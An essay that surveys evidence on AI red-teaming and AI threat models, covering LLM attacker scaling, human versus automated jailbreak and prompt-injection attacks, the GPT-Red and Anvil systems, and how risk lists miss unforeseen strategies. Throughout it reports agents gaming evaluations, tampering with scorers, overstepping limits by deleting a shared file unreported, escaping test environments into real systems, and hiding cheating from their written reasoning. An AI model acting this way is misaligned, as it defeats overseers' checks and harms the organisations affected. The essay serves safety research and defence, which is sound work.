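Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, used language models as the attackers because researchers can pick a stronger or weaker model but can't set a person's ability. They removed the safety training from 22 open models so that they would agree to attack, and tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs, with 29 different targets. Each attacker used published methods that imitate human testers, and had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests. For each pair, the researchers kept the result of the most successful method.

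They measured capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam on subjects from law to physics. The attackers' average success rose almost linearly with their scores. A target's vulnerability fell slowly as its score approached the strongest attacker's, about 0.62, and steeply beyond it.

To turn this into a formula, the researchers put both exam scores and success rates on a logit scale:

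logit(p) = ln(p/(1 - p))

This stretches the scale near 0 and 1, so that going from 98 to 99 percent counts nearly 18 times as much as going from 50 to 51. The capability gap is the attacker's logit score minus the target's. For the typical target, the fitted line was

logit(success) = 1.73 × gap - 0.79

The researchers then used it to forecast how a human red team would do, assuming that the human would score 0.898 on the exam. That is 2.18 on the logit scale. A target that scores 0.95 is at 2.94, so the gap is about -0.77, and

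logit(success) = 1.73 × (-0.77) - 0.79 ≈ -2.12

success = 1/(1 + e^2.12) ≈ 0.11

The same calculation gives these forecasts for other targets:

| Target's exam score | Capability gap | Forecast of human success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.44 | 49% |
| 0.898 | 0 | 31% |
| 0.95 | -0.77 | 11% |
| 0.99 | -2.42 | 0.7% |

The experiment had no human attackers. The human score of 0.898 is an assumption, taken from the estimated accuracy of subject specialists on MMLU, the easier exam from which MMLU-Pro was developed. The strongest attacker in the study scored only 0.62, so the forecast extrapolates well beyond the attackers used to fit it. If the human's score were 0.80, the forecast success rate against a target at 0.95 would drop from 11 percent to 3 percent. A single percentage point in the target's score also makes a large difference near the top of the exam. Success against a target at 0.98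 would be 2.3 percent, over three times the figure for 0.99.

An exam score may also be a poor measure of how well a person attacks. The models' success correlated more strongly with their scores in social sciences, such as psychology, than with their scores in science and engineering. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that attacking a model draws on the same skills as persuading people. They also note that people keep learning and reuse tricks that worked on earlier requests. Some tricks that people discovered work on many models but do not arise naturally in automated attacks. A better method of attack would move the whole curve, as the researchers found when they compared four methods.

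Three Llama 2 models and the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, all from Meta, did not fit the curve. They resisted much more capable attackers. The researchers suggest that Llama 2 was so cautious that it sometimes refused harmless requests, and that Meta had trained the Llama 3 model to resist attacks. Later Llama models followed the same trend as other models. So a developer can make a fairly weak model hard to break, and a failed attack doesn't show that the target was more capable than the attacker.

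### Five hundred people against published defences

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), a study in which real people took part, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. According to Nasr and colleagues, researchers usually tested such defences with a fixed list of old attacks, or with general-purpose attack programs not adapted to the defence. When the team adapted its attacks, the success rate rose above 90 percent for most of the 12.

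The team also held an online competition with more than 500 participants. People succeeded in every scenario they faced, while the fixed attacks succeeded in none. Participants produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, which marks the text that a model should trust, and 178 against Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. An automated search had a success rate above 95 percent against both defences.

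These numbers don't show whether the people or the program did better, because the human figures are counts of successful attacks and the automated figure is a rate. The team also warns against comparing results across defences. It aimed to show that the defences fail, so it chose the attack it thought most likely to beat each one and used different tests for different defences.

A competition also says little about the typical participant. Suppose 500 people each have only a 1 percent chance of breaking a particular defence. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is

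1 - 0.99^500 ≈ 0.993

One successful attacker may be enough to defeat a real defence, but five hired testers are unlikely to do as well as a crowd of 500.

Nasr and colleagues wrote that expert humans routinely outperformed the automated attacks of the time. Within a year, two AI companies had built systems that outperformed expert humans in the companies' own tests.

### GPT-Red

OpenAI described the first of these systems in July 2026, in *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026). The company trained its model GPT-5.5 by self-play against a varied group of defending models. GPT-Red earned a reward when an attack worked, and the defenders earned one for resisting it and finishing their original task. OpenAI used about as much computation for this training as for the reinforcement learning stage of its recent GPT-5 models.

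To compare GPT-Red with people, the researchers took scenarios from a public prompt injection contest held in late 2025, replaced the human-written attacks with ones written by AI systems, and tested these on GPT-5.1. Ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human contestants when it wrote its attacks without testing them first, and much better when it could test drafts on the target. GPT-Red had the highest success rate, well above that of the human contestants.

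Some of the advantage over people therefore came from the chance to test and revise, which needs no special training. On a separate set of ten tasks, where the attacker tried to make a coding agent leak data, GPT-5.5 kept up with GPT-Red on the easy tasks but stopped making progress on the harder ones, while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. The special training seems to matter most when the target is hard to break. However, the contest comparison doesn't control for effort, and GPT-Red's success keeps rising as it gets more computation.

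Wallace and colleagues add that GPT-Red is not necessarily better than people at everything, and that people may still think of scenarios or whole classes of attack that it did not consider. GPT-Red came up with a new type of attack that worked reliably on many models, but three outside researchers, Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, independently discovered the same type at about the same time.

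OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train its next model, GPT-5.6. When the company replayed the contestants' old attacks against the new model, every one failed, including one that was first wrongly graded as a success. GPT-Red itself succeeded in less than 4 percent of its attempts. Neither figure shows how people would now do against GPT-5.6. The replayed attacks were a fixed list, of the kind Nasr and colleagues criticised, whereas contestants who could see their attacks failing would change them.

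### Anvil

Anthropic's system, Anvil, attacks the safeguards on the company's own Claude models. Human testers have a long and uneven record against these safeguards, which include classifiers, programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that a prototype withstood thousands of hours of attacks by people looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on many forbidden questions, but also refused too many harmless requests. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* recounts that four teams got through all eight levels of a public challenge in February 2025, one of them with a universal jailbreak. A later version held up better. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that in more than 1,700 hours of red teaming, no attack got answers to all eight test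 questions that were as detailed as an unprotected model's.

Reports give different dates for Anthropic's Anvil results because the company released them in two steps. On October 19, 2026, Anthropic added a short entry to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals. The entry gave the main result on biological weapons but did not name the system. Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* covered it the next day. Anthropic published the detailed post, which introduced the name Anvil, on November 12 in California. 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, gives the date as November 13, which it already was in Beijing. A week later, Skye and Eam (2026) linked to the post and called it recent in *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*.

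Anvil runs many copies of Claude in parallel. Each one attacks the target, studies the reply and tries again. Anthropic compared Anvil with people in three areas.

The first comparison used eight questions about biological weapons and three generations of classifiers, for a total of 24 combinations. The human attacks came from bounty programmes held between April and September 2026, in which the company paid outsiders for flaws they found. Anvil found a more serious jailbreak than the best human submission in 23 combinations and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks or months. 智东西 reports that in one of these programmes, people spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a severe jailbreak for only one of the eight questions and weaker ones for three others.

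The 24 combinations use the same eight questions three times, so their results are not independent. But on each question, Anvil came out ahead with at least two of the three classifiers. If the two sides were evenly matched, one of them would do this on all eight questions by luck only about once in 128 times.

In the second comparison, the attacker had to get a protected model to carry out a complete cyberattack in a simulated environment. Anvil succeeded in all 24 combinations of task and model, taking between half an hour and three and a half hours to find its first success. Outside experts tried 22 and reported 11 successes. Anthropic accepted only two, because in the other nine the experts had used a second, less protected model to write or run some of the code. That rule makes sense for measuring one model's safeguards, but a real attacker would have no reason to follow it. The official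 score therefore leaves out a practical way the experts found to get around the safeguards.

### 435 requests against 102,200

In the third comparison, the attackers tried to make Claude models reveal the reasoning text that users can't see. Anvil found its first substantial leak after 435 requests, and human experts found theirs after about 102,200, or 235 times as many.

This ratio rests on one first success for each side, so luck matters a great deal. Suppose each side's successes arrive at random at a steady rate. The 95 percent interval for the true ratio of the two rates then runs from

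235/39 ≈ 6

to

235 × 39 ≈ 9,200

where 39 is the standard multiplier for comparing two single waiting times. Anvil was very probably more efficient, but "235 times" is far more precise than the evidence allows. Better evidence comes from what happened next. By the time Anvil had sent as many requests as the experts needed for their first leak, it had succeeded on at least 38 of 76 tasks. The worst leaks were about equally serious on both sides.

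The human experts averaged about one request per second over the little more than 27 hours they took to find their first leak. Nobody writes that fast, so they presumably sent most of their requests with scripts. The test therefore compared people using simple automation with a system that reads each reply and uses it to choose what to try next.

Anvil also usually breaks through more often when it runs on a stronger Claude model, which agrees with what Panfilov and colleagues found for attackers. A company can therefore upgrade its AI red team whenever it upgrades its product, whereas the ability of human testers changes slowly. By the formula, an attacker that is always as capable as its target would keep succeeding about 31 percent of the time, while a human's success rate would continue to fall. But the formula describes models without separate classifiers, so it can't be applied directly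 to Anthropic's products.

### Who finds more kinds of attack?

A red team that finds a thousand versions of one attack may still miss every other kind. Anthropic's researchers therefore sampled the attacks on the biological weapons classifiers and had Claude sort them into types, of which it found 54.

| Who used the type | Number of types |
|---|---|
| Both people and Anvil | 30 |
| Only people | 18 |
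| Only Anvil | 6 |

The human testers used 48 of the 54 types, and Anvil used 36. On this measure the humans were more inventive, even though they lost nearly every individual comparison. Anvil had a higher average score on 21 of the 30 types that both used. The types only Anvil used also scored higher, with a median of 0.65, compared with 0.38 for the types only the humans used.

The counts depend on where Claude drew the line between types. Researchers can also give Anvil starting strategies, so a few of the shared types may have come from people. Still, the pattern resembles chess and Go, where experts already knew most of what the engines played and lost mainly because the engines played it better.

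In a Stanford study from December 2025, Justin Lin and colleagues had ten security professionals and several AI agents look for weaknesses in a real university network with about 8,000 computers. Their best agent, ARTEMIS, came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten people. But it missed a serious flaw that most of the professionals found, because exploiting it meant working through a graphical interface, which the agent handled badly. The professionals, in turn, failed to get into an old server because their web browsers refused to open it, while ARTEMIS got in from a command line. Better tools may since have fixed the agent's trouble with graphical interfaces.

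Automated systems can also look more inventive than they are. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands*, reports on a November 2026 study by researchers in Canada, China and Sweden. The researchers ran two published attack programs, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the same small language model on 560 practice tasks. They then retrained two copies of the model, each on the successful attacks from one program, and tested both copies with three attacks that neither had seen.

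| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks broken | 68.75% | 33.39% |
| Successful attacks collected | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Retrained model's worst result on new attacks | 19 of 40 | 11 of 40 |

The larger collection produced the weaker defence. With only 40 test tasks, the difference could be partly luck, since it is about 1.9 standard errors if we treat the two sets of results as independent. The researchers had also chosen tasks on which the unprotected model was known to fail. But the same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups they tried.

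They blame repetition, at least in part. An attack program that finds a working trick tends to reuse it on task after task. Both programs included a check meant to force variety, but the check measured differences in wording, so a program could pass it with trivial changes to the text.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which Choi and colleagues used for Go openings, shows how little a large collection may contain. Suppose 90 percent of a program's 7,000 attacks use one technique, and ten other techniques account for 1 percent each. The index is

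0.9² + 10 × 0.01² = 0.811

and 1/0.811 ≈ 1.2, so the collection has about as much variety as one or two equally common techniques. A collection of 50 attacks spread evenly over five techniques would have four times as much.

OpenAI's researchers had the same problem in early experiments with a single defender, where their attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training it against several defenders with different strengths helped, because no single trick worked on all of them. In the November study, the attacker instead earned an extra reward for each successful attack that used a new technique. After further training, that study's models resisted off-the-shelf attacks more than 99.5 percent of the time on a public test, but attackers that kept revising for about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10 percent of the 40 hard tasks.

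Human testers repeat themselves too, and a bounty may encourage them to submit whatever worked last time. But people on separate teams start from different experience, so they are much less alike than copies of one model. If an AI attacker and its target belong to the same model family, they may share a blind spot. Schelling described this problem for planners and red teams who think alike, and Tseng and colleagues suspect that something similar causes KataGo's weakness.

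### From breaking a model to predicting one

In all these tests, people told GPT-Red and Anvil what to obtain and scored them on whether they got it. OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on an AI agent that ran a vending machine in its office. The researchers gave GPT-Red three objectives, such as cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, a description of the system, and a simulation to practise on. GPT-Red achieved all three objectives. A red team that has to anticipate a future model's own strategies may have neither the objective nor a simulation.

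The tests are therefore poor evidence that people can't anticipate AI systems. A person who fails to jailbreak a model in 430 hours may still be able to list the ways the model could misuse access to a company's servers.

Anthropic's count of attack types comes closest to measuring foresight, because Anvil is itself an AI system whose strategies people could try to predict. Human testers had independently used 30 of its 36 types (83 percent). But they found these through weeks of trial and error, with feedback after each attempt, and the six types they missed were among the more effective ones. None of these studies ran a proper test, which would ask experts, before the AI system started, to list the types of attack they expected, and then count how many of its successful types were on the list.

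Evidence about models that act on their own comes mainly from accidents. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet from a test environment, or while interacting with one, and gained unauthorised access to three organisations' real systems.

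AI researchers had warned for years that a model might escape from a test environment, but OpenAI's testers didn't know which flaw its models would use, because nobody knew the flaw existed. Anthropic found its own three cases only when it reviewed old records after another company had announced a similar one.

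## Where does the comparison with games break down?

Stockfish can beat any human at chess, but it can only make legal moves. An AI agent working for a company has far more options, so evidence from games is too reassuring in some ways. It is too alarming in others, because skill affects the outcome more in chess than in most of life.

### Every other way to win at chess

A red team preparing for a chess engine can list every legal move in a position, even if it cannot tell which is best, but outside games it cannot list every option. In Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich*, Yudkowsky describes how a player in the real world could try to win at chess by choosing moves likely to fool this particular opponent, annoying the opponent, or offering a bribe of candy. More drastically, the player could drug or shoot the opponent, switch pieces while the opponent looks away, bribe the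 referees, or sabotage the cameras so that the opponent appears to have cheated. In the most exotic case, a machine makes badly designed circuits work as a radio, gets onto a nearby wireless network and builds a smarter agent there. The player could also ignore the game and get whatever winning was supposed to bring in another way.

Yudkowsky argues that almost all real-world problems may be this open-ended, because most real things affect many others. As a working rule, he proposes assuming at least a one in three chance that a superintelligence has strategies people cannot think of. He exempts only systems with very few options, such as one that just reports whether a statement follows from the standard axioms of set theory. He doesn't derive the one in three, so it is better read as his opinion than as an estimate. He also accepts that some of these effects are useless. A pebble thrown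 on Earth pulls very slightly on the Moon, but no agent could use that to control anything.

The list suggests that the rules of a game hide most of what an opponent could do, but that one person could still think of a dozen ways around them.

### Programs that left the rules behind

Programs were finding such ways decades ago. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories from researchers who evolve programs by copying the most successful ones with random changes. In one story, from a 1997 student contest in five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board, an evolved player learned to open with a move extremely far away. The opposing programs expanded their representation of the board to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the game.

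Another program, GenProg, had to repair faulty sorting software. The tests checked only that the output was in order, so GenProg made the software return an empty list. In a third case, Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. He measured each mutant in a separate test and removed any that outpaced its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop copying themselves while it lasted.

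These stories can't show how often programs behave like this, because the organisers picked them from 90 submissions for being surprising.

Language models now do similar things. In 2025 Alexander Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, told models to beat a chess engine, and some cheated. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, call that setting a toy and built eight others. In one, a model short of its sales quota could reach it by recording an invalid sale. In another, a model sorting a user's email could hide a message recommending a better email assistant. Every model they tested exploited such openings at least some of the time in most of the settings. In four pairs of models compared before and after training in step-by-step reasoning, the rate of exploitation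 rose by between 32 and 170 percent. The commercial models tested, such as Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4, are now several generations old.

The best figures on cheating by current models come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. One agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and did not report it.

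OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, and two Google models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, in 8.0 and 18.6 percent. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives 4.1 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and, at the bottom of the ranking, 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Developers can evidently reduce cheating a great deal, but even the lowest rate adds up. If an agent cheats in 0.8 percent of tasks, independently each time, the chance that it cheats at least once in 100 tasks is

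1 - 0.992^100 ≈ 0.55

AI models have sometimes acted outside the tests they were placed in. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed cases in which models under security testing reached real outside systems. In August, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported more unauthorised actions by agents in a safety evaluation, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*.

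### Unclear goals, hidden moves and late results

The rules of chess also define the opponent's goal. Someone who gives an agent a task doesn't know whether the agent is aiming to complete it or only to pass the check at the end.

A chess arbiter can say at once whether a move is legal, but with an AI agent it can even be unclear whether a rule has been broken. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) planted a folder containing the solution and the tests in each of 89 programming tasks, and counted opening it as cheating. When given no warning, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol opened the folder in 34.5 percent of runs. But the notice in the folder only explained what the files were for and did not forbid reading them. In one run, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, told the user, and offered to start again without them. Reasonable people could disagree about whether it cheated in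 that run.

Chess players see every move their opponent makes, but an AI agent may act where nobody is watching, and its own account is a poor substitute for observation. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes cybersecurity tests in which every model sometimes tried to cheat. A Chinese news report on the work, *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), gives rates of 7.8 to 14.1 percent of runs for five models. When AISI asked the models about these attempts, the models described them as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often left out the cheating. AISI used another model to look for cheating in the records, and that model may have missed some.

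A chess game ends within hours, and the loser knows they have lost. By contrast, in July Anthropic disclosed incidents going back as far as April. It managed to reach two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

The loser of a chess game can also replay it and use an engine to find the mistakes. Most harm outside games happens once, and nobody can rerun the event with a different defence. AI agents are a partial exception, because their actions often leave detailed records. Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs and found all three incidents by the day after it started. It could do this because it had kept the records and knew what to look for.

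All these differences mean that games make a red team's task look easier than it is. Go professionals had a known goal, a visible board and an engine to consult, and it still took them about a year and a half to improve. A red team without those advantages should expect to learn more slowly.

### What skill can't buy

Other differences make the comparison with games too alarming, most obviously luck. Chess involves none, while backgammon and poker involve plenty. Programs have surpassed people at both, but a small advantage in skill takes many games to show. A player with a 60 percent chance of winning each game will win a match of 101 games about 98 percent of the time, but will lose a one-time contest 40 percent of the time. But an agent that can fail unnoticed and try again gets some of the benefit of a long match.

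Chaos, the obstacle to long-range weather forecasts, limits skill more strictly. In AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson compare three games. People already play tic-tac-toe perfectly, while in chess it was possible to play much better than the best humans. In pinball, no player, however intelligent, can plan a shot that bounces more than a few times.

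Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, works this out for a ball bouncing between three round disks. Suppose the ball's path is slightly off when it hits a disk. The curved surface turns that into an error in direction, which pushes the ball further off course on the way to the next disk. If R is the radius of each disk and L the distance between them, each bounce multiplies the error by at least 2L/R. With R = 2 cm and L = 5 cm, the error after N bounces is at least

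5^N × the initial error

Start with an error the size of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres. After 12 bounces it has grown to

5^12 × 10⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.024 metres

or 2.4 cm. This is more than the radius of a disk, so the ball may miss the next one completely.

Suppose a person can aim to within a tenth of a millimetre. That error passes 2 cm on the fourth bounce. A machine that aimed a million times more precisely would lose track of the ball on the twelfth bounce, so the extra precision would gain it only eight more.

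Yet some people are much better at pinball than others. Heninger explains that professionals catch the ball with the flippers and aim it up a ramp that scores well and returns it to them. They keep the ball away from the parts of the table where they can't predict its path. A capable AI system could likewise prefer plans that avoid unpredictable steps.

AI Impacts gives this as one reason the argument may be weaker than it first appears. Engineers can sometimes remove the chaos, make it irrelevant, or control which of several chaotic patterns occurs. It is also hard to prove that a system with many variables, such as an economy, is chaotic.

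Heninger and Johnson apply the same reasoning to persuasion. A superintelligence might try out arguments on a simulated copy of someone's brain and then use the one that worked. But parts of the brain seem to be chaotic, and where they are, even a nearly perfect copy would stop matching the original within about a second. This makes precisely engineered manipulation less likely, but does much less to rule out the items on Yudkowsky's list, because offering a bribe only requires knowing that people tend to like money.

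In 2022 the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued more broadly that great intelligence is less useful over long periods. They pointed to Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives, whose work involves longer-term goals. They concluded that people using narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence. AI Impacts considers this unlikely, because chief executives may be selected partly for other qualities, such as charisma, and because people are bad at many tasks where chaos does not prevent prediction. On this view, a superintelligence's advantage is smaller than one might expect, but well above zero.

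Missing information and delay also limit what skill can achieve. The best poker player can't see the other players' cards, and a brilliant chemist still has to wait for an experiment to finish. Delay slows the defenders' learning as well as the attacker's. An accurate simulation removes much of the delay, as when GPT-Red practised on a model of the office vending machine before attacking the real one.

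Resources also matter, as the games at knight odds showed. People currently control the electricity, money and computers that AI systems need, which is a much larger advantage than an extra knight. But a chess engine can only win back the knight by outplaying its opponent on the board, while an AI agent might acquire resources in ways its owners never see.

### Defenders can change the rules

The comparison with games overstates the danger in one respect. A chess player has to meet every threat with a legal move and can't remove the opponent's queen just because it is too strong, whereas people who run AI systems can cut off internet access, require approval for certain actions or shut the system down. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day its review turned up suspicious records.

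New rules can have loopholes too. Ofria first changed his test so that the organisms could not recognise it. They then evolved to sometimes skip the tasks that sped up their copying, so some of them passed the test by luck. He solved the problem by tracking whole family lines and removing any organism that copied itself faster than its ancestors. Lehman and colleagues also describe physicists who used evolution to search for stable arrangements of carbon atoms and got one with every atom at the same point in space. After they corrected their model, the next results broke a different law of physics, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

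Repairing the rules can still help against a stronger system. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), weaker models repaired the scoring of 295 tasks on which Claude Opus 5 had managed to cheat. Opus 5 then tried to cheat three more times on each task, and on 201 of them it failed every time.

But a defender has to notice a problem before changing the rules, and by then other agents may have learned from it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents built on six leading models. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent cheated too, including agents of a type that rarely cheated alone. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 percent still cheated. Testing agents one at a time would miss this effect.

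### New kinds of act and new instances of old ones

An unexpected action by an AI system may be a new kind of act or only a new instance of a familiar kind. Defenders can prepare for a familiar kind of act without predicting the exact instance.

The distinction depends on how broadly one describes a kind. "The system does something its designers did not intend" covers every case and helps nobody. A fairer test is whether someone had written down, before the event, a description specific enough to suggest a defence that would have worked. The cases above come out roughly as follows:

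| Case | Had anyone listed the kind? | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe contest, 1997 | Apparently not the students | Winning by crashing the other programs |
| Ofria's organisms | Not Ofria | Behaving differently during a test |
| Models told to beat a chess engine, 2025 | Yes | Language models did it |
| AISI's cybersecurity tests, 2026 | Yes | The particular shortcuts |
| Models reaching outside systems, 2026 | Yes | The particular routes |

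The surprising kinds of strategy in this table came from simple programs that were far less capable than the people who ran them. The organisms had no plan, and random variation found an option that Ofria had not considered, though somebody else might have. Security engineers in 1997 knew that an oversized input can crash a program, so a student with that background could have foreseen the winning move.

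Once a new kind of behaviour has surprised people, testers add it to the list of things they check for. They now routinely check whether models behave differently in tests, so a model that does this today is showing a known kind of behaviour. NIST, the US standards agency, writes that researchers "have long known" that AI systems exploit loopholes in their tasks. AISI notes that others had already documented the behaviour it found, but warns that more capable models could find unforeseen ways to cheat.

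Roth and colleagues' experiment gives some idea of how much it helps to know what kind of cheating to expect. A general warning not to exploit any vulnerability reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating rate from 34.5 to 15.9 percent. Telling it not to open files containing solutions or tests reduced the rate to zero, even without naming the folder. But Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cheated more often after the general warning, and still opened the folder in 16.3 percent of runs when the instructions named it and forbade reading it.

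The recent cases probably make AI systems look more predictable than they are, because testers mostly count what they already know to look for. Roth and colleagues' test records only the cheats they planted, so they describe their rates as a lower bound. Gray Swan also chose its scenarios in advance. An agent that did something entirely new might pass both tests.

Collections of incidents from ordinary use are less restricted. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by the evaluation group METR, contains 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intentions. METR scores each case for how far the agent overstepped its task and how much it concealed, and 25 involve some of both. METR chose these familiar categories to organise the cases, and an act that fits both can still be new in other ways.

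*Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, gathers 3,607 public complaints by users. A language model sorted them into categories such as destructive actions and test tampering, and put 1,555 (43.1 percent) under "other misalignment". The complaints are unverified, and each can carry several labels. Many of the 1,555 may involve kinds of behaviour nobody had listed, or the categories may just have been too narrow. Finding out would require reading them and comparing each with threat models written before it.

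## How should threat models allow for strategies nobody has thought of?

Limiting what an AI system can affect is the most dependable way to prepare for strategies nobody has listed, because a good limit holds whatever strategy the system uses. Today's threat models rely more on lists of known dangers, which their writers acknowledge are incomplete.

### How companies draw up the list

Anthropic publishes a report on the catastrophic risks from its models every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The August 2026 edition rates the dangers from misaligned models (ones with aims their developers did not intend), from AI systems that take over research and development, and from help with chemical or biological weapons. It lists eight ways misalignment could lead to catastrophe, including some in which a model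 sabotages safety research, escapes from the company's computers or influences a major government's decisions.

The report splits the expected harm from misalignment into three parts:

total = harm through the eight pathways + harm through any other pathway + harm from misalignment that someone caused on purpose

Anthropic judges the middle part to be small, mainly because its staff thought hard about how misalignment could lead to catastrophe and these were the pathways they found. But if people cannot list what would never occur to them, as Schelling argued, their hard thinking is weak evidence that little is missing. Elsewhere Anthropic has claimed less. In February it wrote that it was focusing on "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks". In April it corrected its risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview to make clear that some statements covered only failures like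 those it had already identified, "not all future alignment risks".

The European Union has a more formal procedure in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary 2025 code that developers of the most advanced models can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign the code must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation. They also list other possible risks, using sources such as expert interviews and incident records, and write scenarios for each risk they identify.

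The code makes some allowance for unforeseen risks. It calls its catalogue of risk sources "non-exhaustive", and it requires open-ended testing to look for "unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". But companies do this testing as part of analysing a risk they have already identified. Testers studying a model's knowledge of weapons would need luck to notice an unrelated danger and add it to the list.

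Many companies also set capability thresholds, levels of measured ability at which they promise to act. Under Meta's framework, for example, the company does not release a model it rates as high risk and stops developing one it rates as critical. A threshold works only for an ability that somebody has decided to measure. Bengio and colleagues compare 12 such frameworks and find that most concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, hacking and advanced autonomy.

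Companies use expert red teams partly to catch what the lists and thresholds miss. Bengio and colleagues warn that "the absence of identified risks does not imply that those risks are low", since red teams often overlook bugs, especially with little access or few resources. Bengio and colleagues add that it is hard to predict whether safeguards will protect against "unknown unknowns".

### What the lists missed in 2026

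The security blog rud.is (2026) points out that Anthropic's August report gives offensive hacking no chapter, rating or threshold of its own, even though hacking prompted more of the report's changes than anything else. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents when it raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

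But many people had already thought of hacking. It is one of the four compulsory risks in the EU code, and most of the frameworks that Bengio and colleagues compared include it. A company can find this sort of gap by reading other people's lists, but that won't help with a danger missing from all of them.

An assessment can also be wrong when its list of threats is right. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for eleven months, and that the August report downgraded the safety verdict Anthropic had given itself in February. Anthropic already knew about the danger and had a defence against it, so preventing the mistake required someone to check that the filters were on, rather than to imagine more threats.

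Outsiders can rarely make such checks. METR had access to some non-public material when it reviewed Anthropic's February argument that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the argument did not adequately support this rating. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research institute GovAI, welcomes Anthropic's risk reports but notes that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself. Established standards offer limited help because, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes, most of those written for AI predate general-purpose models.

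### Counting the kinds seen only once

Statisticians have a way to estimate how much a list is missing. I. J. Good published it in 1953, reporting on wartime work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, the British code-breaking centre, as *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) recounts. Suppose a red team has 200 findings, sorts them into kinds, and sees that 12 kinds have turned up exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next finding will be of a new kind is

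12/200 = 0.06

or 6 percent.

To see why, pick one of the 200 findings at random and pretend that it arrived last. It would have been new only if none of the other 199 was of the same kind, and that is true of 12 findings out of 200. If the next finding comes from the same source as the others, it should be new about as often. In symbols, if kind i turns up with probability pᵢ, the chance that the next finding after n is new is

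Σ pᵢ(1 - pᵢ)^n

and the average value of the estimate is

Σ pᵢ(1 - pᵢ)^(n-1)

which is almost the same when n is 200. With only 12 kinds seen once, though, chance alone could easily move the estimate by two percentage points.

The estimate doesn't show how many kinds are missing or how bad they are. Six percent could mean 12 missing kinds that each account for 0.5 percent of findings, or 600 that each account for 0.01 percent. The estimate would be the same even if one of them were catastrophic.

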